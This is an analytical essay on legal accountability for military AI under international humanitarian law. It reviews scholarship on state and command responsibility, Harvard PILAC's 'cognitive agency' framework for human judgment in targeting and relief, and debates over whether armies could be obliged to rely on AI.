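Pacholska agrees with Human Rights Watch that military AI may cause problems for individual responsibility, but thinks the debate has neglected state responsibility. She imagines an army base with an automated defence system that can identify approaching people as threats. Villagers fleeing an armed group approach the base at night, carrying machetes for protection, and do not respond to lights and audio warnings. In one version, human sentries confirm that the villagers look hostile and the commander authorises fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without separate confirmation.

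Pacholska finds that if the commander in the first version took every feasible precaution, the state committed no breach, even though people checked the target and a person gave the order. In the second version the state did commit a breach, because it had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Lawyers can attribute this breach to the state because the commander chose to use the weapon. So the state escapes responsibility in the version with more human involvement. Pacholska concludes that this gap comes from IHL's treatment of honest mistakes and would exist whether the bad information came from sentries or from software.

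This is persuasive as an account of the law, and it explains why the family in the van might lose even against the state. Its weakness is treating a sentry's error and a software error as interchangeable. An army can question a sentry about a mistake but may not be able to find out why its software made one, and the software may repeat the mistake in every unit that uses the same version. Those differences bear on whether relying on the software was reasonable. What states do after such strikes would be better evidence. If governments regularly accepted legal responsibility for honest mistakes, instead of paying without admitting it, Pacholska's reading of the rule would be hard to sustain.

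State responsibility also does little for the public of the state that carried out the strike. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that state responsibility settles matters only between states. It does not require the state to disclose the record of who authorised an attack to a legislature, an independent oversight body or the public.

### Could courts adapt?

Michael Scharf and Isabelle Bazzy want judges to close the gap with existing doctrines. Their main proposal is to treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate". A commander must train subordinates, step in when they are about to break the law, and discipline them afterwards. For software, training would mean careful design and testing, and stepping in would mean monitoring with the power to override. Discipline would fall on the people behind the system, since there is no point in punishing a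 program. Scharf and Bazzy would treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders too, and hold them to a "should have known" standard.

This approach is attractive because it reaches the people who set the policy. In the van case, a prosecutor could ask what the commander knew about the software's error rate and why officers had only seconds to check its labels. Commanders would also no longer benefit from staying ignorant. Scharf and Bazzy report that Lavender initially flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinian men, and that the army used it widely despite an error rate of about 10%. A commander who knew that figure could hardly call the resulting mistakes unforeseeable.

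Command responsibility is hard to apply to war algorithms because it depends on a subordinate's crime, and software cannot form the intent that makes a killing a war crime. A judge would have to pretend that the software had this intent, or punish the commander for negligence when nobody had committed the underlying offence. The duties that Scharf and Bazzy describe are sensible, but making a breach of them a war crime looks more like a task for a treaty than for a court.

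Scharf and Bazzy base a second argument on the International Criminal Court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel. Katanga did not carry out the attack on the village of Bogoro himself, but the court convicted him as an accessory because he knowingly contributed to the crimes of the group that did. Scharf and Bazzy think people who knowingly rely on risky software could be accessories in a similar way, with the software as a "digital co-perpetrator". They reject strict liability, which would not require a guilty mind. The analogy is weaker in the van case, because Katanga helped a group that was attacking civilians, whereas the officer was trying to hit a military target. It works better for an army that keeps using a system after learning that it regularly marks civilians as targets, though no one has yet been prosecuted on such facts.

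### The Harvard report's position

Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh agree with parts of each side. PILAC concluded that IHL and international criminal law already address many of the concerns about autonomous weapons, and offer more avenues than the debate usually considers. In Lawfare, Blum and colleagues argued that the two formal routes "should not be discounted", a position close to Pacholska's later view. But they also doubted whether a criminal law built around individuals could cope with learning systems whose control is spread among many people, a concern Bo has since developed in more detail.

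PILAC itself emphasized enforcement, observing that in practice states and individuals seldom face legal responsibility for wartime violations of any kind. In December 2015, the parties to the Geneva Conventions had failed to gather enough political support for a new forum on compliance with IHL. PILAC took this as a sign that states did not want more scrutiny of their conduct. It concluded that the two formal routes would not be enough, even together, and that people who want accountability should also pursue softer measures.

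The diagnosis is convincing because it does not depend on any forecast about technology. Even if every scholar agreed that the strike on the van was unlawful, the family would still need a court or a willing government. The remedy is more doubtful, because a state that refuses formal enforcement can also refuse softer measures, which cannot legally bind it. Israel, for example, has not joined a United States-backed agreement on the responsible use of military AI or ratified the 1977 protocol that requires legal reviews of new weapons, according to Scharf and Bazzy. The authors foresaw some of this, since they expected social pressure to work only on governments that respond to it and warned that ideological or commercial interests drive many existing initiatives.

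Soft scrutiny is more likely to work where it does not need a government's consent. Engineers can build logs into a product before any army buys it, and a contractor with customers in several countries may have to meet the strictest customer's demands. Governments may also accept guidance that they helped to prepare. The Dutch foreign ministry, for example, launched the commission behind GC REAIM's guidance on military AI, *Responsible by Design* (2025). The tougher proposals in Responsible Statecraft, such as compulsory disclosure of algorithms after a strike and independent investigators with binding access, would again need states' consent, because only states can grant those powers.

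Soft scrutiny should be judged by whether it changes what armies do when no court can compel them. Investigators could look for systems that an army withdrew or retrained after a critical audit, and for contracts that a company lost because its software kept no usable records. If such cases occur only in countries whose courts already investigate their soldiers, soft scrutiny adds little where formal law is weakest.

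## Whether legal judgments in war can be left to machines: the Harvard program's later research

Responsibility for an unlawful strike depends partly on who made the legal judgments behind it. The 2016 report left open whether an algorithm could ever make such judgments. PILAC gave four examples of them, drawing on a working paper that Switzerland had submitted to the Geneva talks that April.

One such legal judgment is whether a person is a civilian. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who is in doubt must presume that the person is. A similar presumption protects houses, schools and other buildings that normally have a civilian use. Software can calculate a 90% probability that a man is a fighter, but the protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption, so whoever sets the cut-off is making a legal judgment, perhaps without knowing it.

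Another legal judgment is whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A program can estimate how many people a bomb will kill, but the law has no formula for weighing those deaths against the military value of a bridge.

The ban on perfidy raises a subtler problem. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects them, or obliges them to protect someone else, and then betraying that trust to harm them. A soldier commits perfidy by waving a white flag and then shooting the troops who come to accept the surrender, but not by hiding under a camouflage net. A program trained in simulated battles might learn that opponents hold their fire near an ambulance. It would then have to distinguish that restraint, which it may not exploit, from something like fog, which it may.

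The remaining example is the rule in the Hague Regulations of 1907 that forbids an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it. An officer who wants to flatten an orchard must therefore know what the operation is for and whether another route would work.

These questions were about what machines could do, but over the next ten years PILAC's researchers increasingly studied what the people using the machines must still do themselves.

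### From the 2018 grant to "Three Pathways"

In 2018 the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative gave Modirzadeh and Lewis $280,000 for two years of research comparing how different countries design and deploy war algorithms and exploring how to test these algorithms against international law. Hwang, writing for the funder in *AI Initiative Supporting Independent Analysis on the Algorithms of War*, explained that the debate had centred on robots and other physical systems that take part in attacks, though the technology probably had much wider uses.

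That December PILAC held a two-day workshop at Harvard with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the US Naval War College. Participants could not attribute what others said there, but the ICRC published short comments by several of them. In theirs, Modirzadeh and Lewis criticised their own profession, writing that IHL scholars and practitioners lacked "a sufficient understanding of AI" and that many "don't know what they don't know". They argued that until lawyers were candid about this, they would struggle to understand war algorithms, let alone regulate them. They added that inviting a technical expert to the next conference would not be enough, because lawyers had to learn the subject themselves.

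This was an impression, not a survey finding, but another comment suggests why it mattered. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who studies machine learning at the University of Utah, complained that the workshop had not really discussed where the data would come from. He warned that apparently innocuous choices about data and training build value judgments into a model. The cut-off for treating a man as a fighter is one such choice, and lawyers who don't know it exists won't question it.

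By 2020 the Geneva talks were deadlocked over whether existing law was enough. In *Three Pathways to Secure Greater Respect for International Law concerning War Algorithms*, Lewis (2020) suggested that governments and others could publicly state their positions on the main legal questions, take measures concerning their own conduct, and take steps to influence the conduct of others. Lewis thought each of the three was arguably necessary and none was sufficient. The advice is sensible, but it left governments to work out what their positions should be.

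### What the law asks of a person who relies on AI

In *On 'Responsible AI' in War* (2022), Lewis started from the idea that international law presupposes human agents, and inferred that people must be able to administer, discern, attribute, understand and assess any use of AI in armed conflict. Lewis and Sweeney developed this into a fuller legal framework in *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (2025). They thank Modirzadeh, who is not an author of the paper, for help with conceptualizing and editing it.

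Lewis and Sweeney's premise is that only people can carry out a state's duties under IHL. A state acts through its officials and soldiers, and nobody else could have acted for it when governments laid the foundations of the law. The two found no state that expressly disagreed and several that had expressed similar views. According to the US military's law-of-war manual, for instance, persons rather than weapons must comply with the law. Lewis and Sweeney concede that silence from other states does not prove agreement, but they think the premise stands until states deliberately change the law.

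They then argue that the responsible person must exercise "cognitive agency", which requires a "conscientious and intentional operation of mind". Conscientious means being aware of the legal duty, and intentional means setting out to perform it in good faith. The person must also ensure that someone or something performs each mental task the duty involves "to a sufficient standard". Software may perform some of these tasks if the law permits, but a person who merely "rubber stamps" its output would arguably fail the test.

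This differs from the guilty mind a prosecutor must prove. The officer who approved the strike on the family's van in the earlier case did not intend to attack civilians and so probably committed no war crime. But an officer who never considered whether the van was military would have failed to exercise cognitive agency, and in Lewis and Sweeney's view that failure would contribute to a breach by the state.

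They present this as a restatement of existing law, and admit that "cognitive agency" is not a recognised legal term. The account is most convincing for rules that themselves call for judgment. The 1977 protocol, for example, addresses part of the proportionality rule to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can only be people. Lewis and Sweeney make the same claim about every duty in IHL, which is less convincing. An army that never shells a hospital obeys the ban on attacking hospitals whether or not anybody thinks about the ban. Likewise, if a program ranked the wounded strictly by medical urgency, it is hard to see how the army would have broken the rule requiring that order merely because no doctor had it in mind. The general law of state responsibility does not require any particular state of mind unless the rule itself does. The framework is therefore a plausible reading of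 existing law on proportionality, but when applied to all of IHL it looks more like a proposal.

### One strike, eight tasks

Lewis and Sweeney break the proportionality rule into eight mental tasks. Suppose software finds a rocket launcher in a garage at night. It estimates from phone signals that four civilians are asleep next door, and it recommends a particular bomb. The officer expects the launcher to move in ten minutes. The table sets out what each task might involve in this case.

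| Task | What the officer has to settle |
|---|---|
| Gather information about civilians | Whether the phone count misses children |
| Gather information about civilian objects | Whether the map shows a clinic that opened last month |
| Gather information about the military advantage and assess it | Whether the launcher works, and what the enemy could do without it |
| Consider whether the information is good enough | Whether to use some of the ten minutes for a drone pass |
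| Estimate the civilian harm | Whether the walls next door would withstand this bomb |
| Judge what harm would be excessive | How many civilian deaths this advantage could justify |
| Compare the expected harm with the advantage | Whether the strike would exceed that limit |
| Refrain from an excessive attack | Whether to call off the strike |

Software could help with the gathering and the estimate. Lewis and Sweeney do not say which tasks it may take over, and they expect states to differ. Some might reserve every task for people, while others might reserve only value judgments, such as what counts as excessive. Lewis and Sweeney end by asking governments whether the responsible people may rely on AI for any of the tasks and, if so, under what conditions. A government that answered would be following the first of Lewis's three pathways.

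An officer who approves the strike as soon as it appears on the screen fails the test, while one who knows that the phone count misses children, and orders a drone pass because of it, seems to satisfy it. The difficult case is an officer who reads the screen, thinks honestly for 20 seconds and agrees. Lewis and Sweeney expressly leave aside what a person must do in practice to show the required operation of mind, so their framework does not yet distinguish brief thought from automatic approval. An army could get some evidence by planting false proposals in exercises and counting how many its officers reject. If the officers approve nearly all the false proposals, their review is a formality, even if they are sincere.

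Armies might also try to make the value judgment in advance. A headquarters could decide, months before a strike, that four civilian deaths are acceptable in an attack on any rocket launcher, and let software apply that limit. People would still have made the judgment, but the legal rule compares the expected harm with the "concrete and direct" advantage of an attack. A fixed number cannot reflect whether a particular launcher is about to fire or has been broken for a year, so somebody would still have to look at each case.

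### When there is little time to think

The officer in this example has ten minutes. Modirzadeh (2025), in *Violent, Vicious, and Fast*, describes American military lawyers preparing for a war in which officers may have much less time. They have in mind large-scale combat against an enemy of comparable strength, above all China. Planners want commanders to strike as soon as an opportunity arises. They also expect the enemy to disrupt communications, so junior commanders would have to make grave decisions without asking their superiors. The targeting rules would still require what Modirzadeh calls "deeply context-dependent judgments".

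Her article is mainly about lawyers, not AI, and she deliberately takes no side on whose reading of the law is correct. But she concludes that the lawyers' project would tilt the law away from humanitarian restraint and towards military necessity. This matters for the cognitive-agency framework because how demanding a "sufficient standard" is depends on how the law is read. A lawyer who thinks the law requires very little of a commander in a fast war could accept a few seconds' thought as enough. Speed would also give commanders a reason to depend on software, although Modirzadeh notes that jamming might disable the networked systems they are used to.

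Neil Davison and Netta Goussac, two advisers in the ICRC's arms unit, took the opposite position after the 2018 workshop. If people needed more time to play a meaningful part in decisions, they wrote, "so be it". Any serious duty to think requires accepting that delay, but an army that believes it is fighting for survival is unlikely to slow down unless its enemy does too.

### Diplomats and relief officials

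On 28 February 2025, PILAC, Egypt's mission to the UN and the African Union's legal office held a workshop on AI and IHL in New York. More than 90 diplomats attended, according to Harvard Law School. "At its core, IHL is about human beings," Modirzadeh told them, adding that abstract discussions of law often lose sight of this and that discussions of AI can make the problem worse. She asked what people must do to ensure that AI "remains a tool to help uphold the law", and how AI affects those caught up in war. She said the workshop was meant for open inquiry, since PILAC assumes that "all states make and interpret international law".

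The day's program reflected the complaint she and Lewis had made after the 2018 workshop. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, explained how algorithms that learn differ from those that follow fixed rules. Modirzadeh and Lewis then covered the law, drawing heavily on the cognitive-agency paper.

PILAC has since extended the framework beyond attacks. *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict* (Lewis and Wiheba, 2026) applies it to governments that use AI to deliver or regulate relief. Modirzadeh again helped conceptualize and edit the paper but did not write it. Lewis and Wiheba suggest that a government considering such a tool should identify its legal duties and humanitarian aims, the mental tasks these involve, and the part the AI would play. It should then ask whether the tool would help or harm those aims, and whether the responsible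 official could still exercise enough cognitive agency.

One of their examples is facial recognition at a site where displaced people collect aid. The software compares each face with a register and reports a match, a non-match or uncertainty. It might reduce duplicate claims and speed up the queue. But it may make more errors with some groups than with others, the register may be incomplete, and someone could later use the data to find and detain people. IHL forbids adverse distinction in relief, which means excluding people on discriminatory grounds. Officials must therefore be able to recognise when they should give aid despite a non-match. If an injury has changed a woman's face, an official who sends her away solely because of the software's result has not judged whether she needs aid.

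Another example is a model that forecasts hunger and proposes routes for relief convoys. It could reveal needs that officials had overlooked, or propose routes to the wrong districts because its data came from places at peace. Lewis and Wiheba would ask whether officials treat the forecast as background information or as the decision.

The 2026 paper is more practical than its predecessor on how to tell whether a person is really deciding. It lists things an outsider could check, such as how much the outputs influence decisions in practice, whether officials can understand and challenge them, and what training and review procedures exist. The framework is easier to apply here than in targeting, because a refused applicant can often come back the next day. Lewis and Wiheba acknowledge that few public examples exist of states relying heavily on AI for this work, so their advice is largely preparation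 for future use.

HLS PILAC's *Events and Activities* also lists Lewis's part in a Red Cross meeting in Kyiv on 15 April 2026 about the legal review of weapons whose development, purchase and modification are decentralised. Decentralisation is a serious problem for software, because a legal review done before purchase is of little use once a front-line unit has altered the program.

### Could armies be obliged to use AI?

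The framework puts the burden of justification on people who want to rely on machines. Yuval Shany, an Israeli international lawyer who took part in the 2018 workshop, thought the burden might one day reverse. He accepted that AI was not then fit to make battlefield decisions alone. But in his comment for the ICRC, he argued that the law should depend on evidence about how people and machines compare. If machines proved systematically less prone to mistakes, and less subject to fear or hatred, armies would have to use them in making decisions. An army that refused might be failing to take a reasonable precaution.

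Shany would keep a person in the process as part of a "double lock". The person could call off an attack the AI had recommended, but should not order one if the better-informed AI had identified the target as a civilian or predicted excessive harm. He expected people in some settings to become a check on the machine instead of the main decision-maker.

Brigadier General Pat Huston, who then commanded the US Army's legal school, raised similar questions about autonomous weapons. He asked whether the law would oblige armies to use them, and whether ethics would oblige armies to pursue them, if they proved more precise than traditional weapons and caused less collateral damage. He left both questions open and insisted that humans should make the key decisions.

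Much of this is compatible with Lewis and Sweeney's view, because they separate responsibility for a duty from the tasks it involves. A commander remains responsible for estimating civilian harm even if software makes the estimate. They accept that in some circumstances one might argue that a commander ought to rely on AI. Shany's double lock also fits the presumption of civilian status, since a warning from a reliable system is a good reason for doubt.

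The two positions conflict if human involvement makes the results worse. Suppose trials showed that software acting alone killed fewer civilians than officers using the same software. Lewis and Sweeney could reply that the law requires a responsible person until states change it. That may be correct, but it does not explain why states should keep a rule under which more civilians die. To defend the rule, Lewis and Sweeney would need another reason, such as that somebody must be answerable for each decision to kill.

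Neither Shany nor Huston cited any error rates. The comparison between human and machine error, which Heller also relies on, would need better evidence than a single percentage. In an imaginary city with 1,000,000 civilians and 5,000 fighters, software that correctly flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians would flag 4,500 fighters and 10,000 civilians, so about 69% of the people flagged would be civilians. A human analyst who considers only people seen carrying weapons starts from a very different group, so comparing the two error rates directly would be meaningless.

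A fair test would give the same cases to officers alone, to software alone and to officers using the software. The cases would include disguises, crowded streets and jamming, and the results would count missed fighters as well as civilians wrongly flagged as fighters. Someone independent of the army would have to establish who the targets were.

Even a trial like this would help with only some of the judgments that the 2016 report listed. Researchers can check whether a program identifies fighters correctly, at least in clear cases, because there is a fact to check against. Tess Bridgeman, a former legal adviser to the US National Security Council, made a similar distinction after the workshop. She favoured AI where it measurably exceeds human capacity, as in scanning large amounts of video, and wanted people to keep the complex judgments. Whether four deaths are excessive is one of those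 complex judgments, and there is no record of right answers to test a program against. Researchers could measure how often a program agrees with experienced commanders, but if the commanders accept civilian deaths too readily, a program that matched them perfectly would repeat their error.
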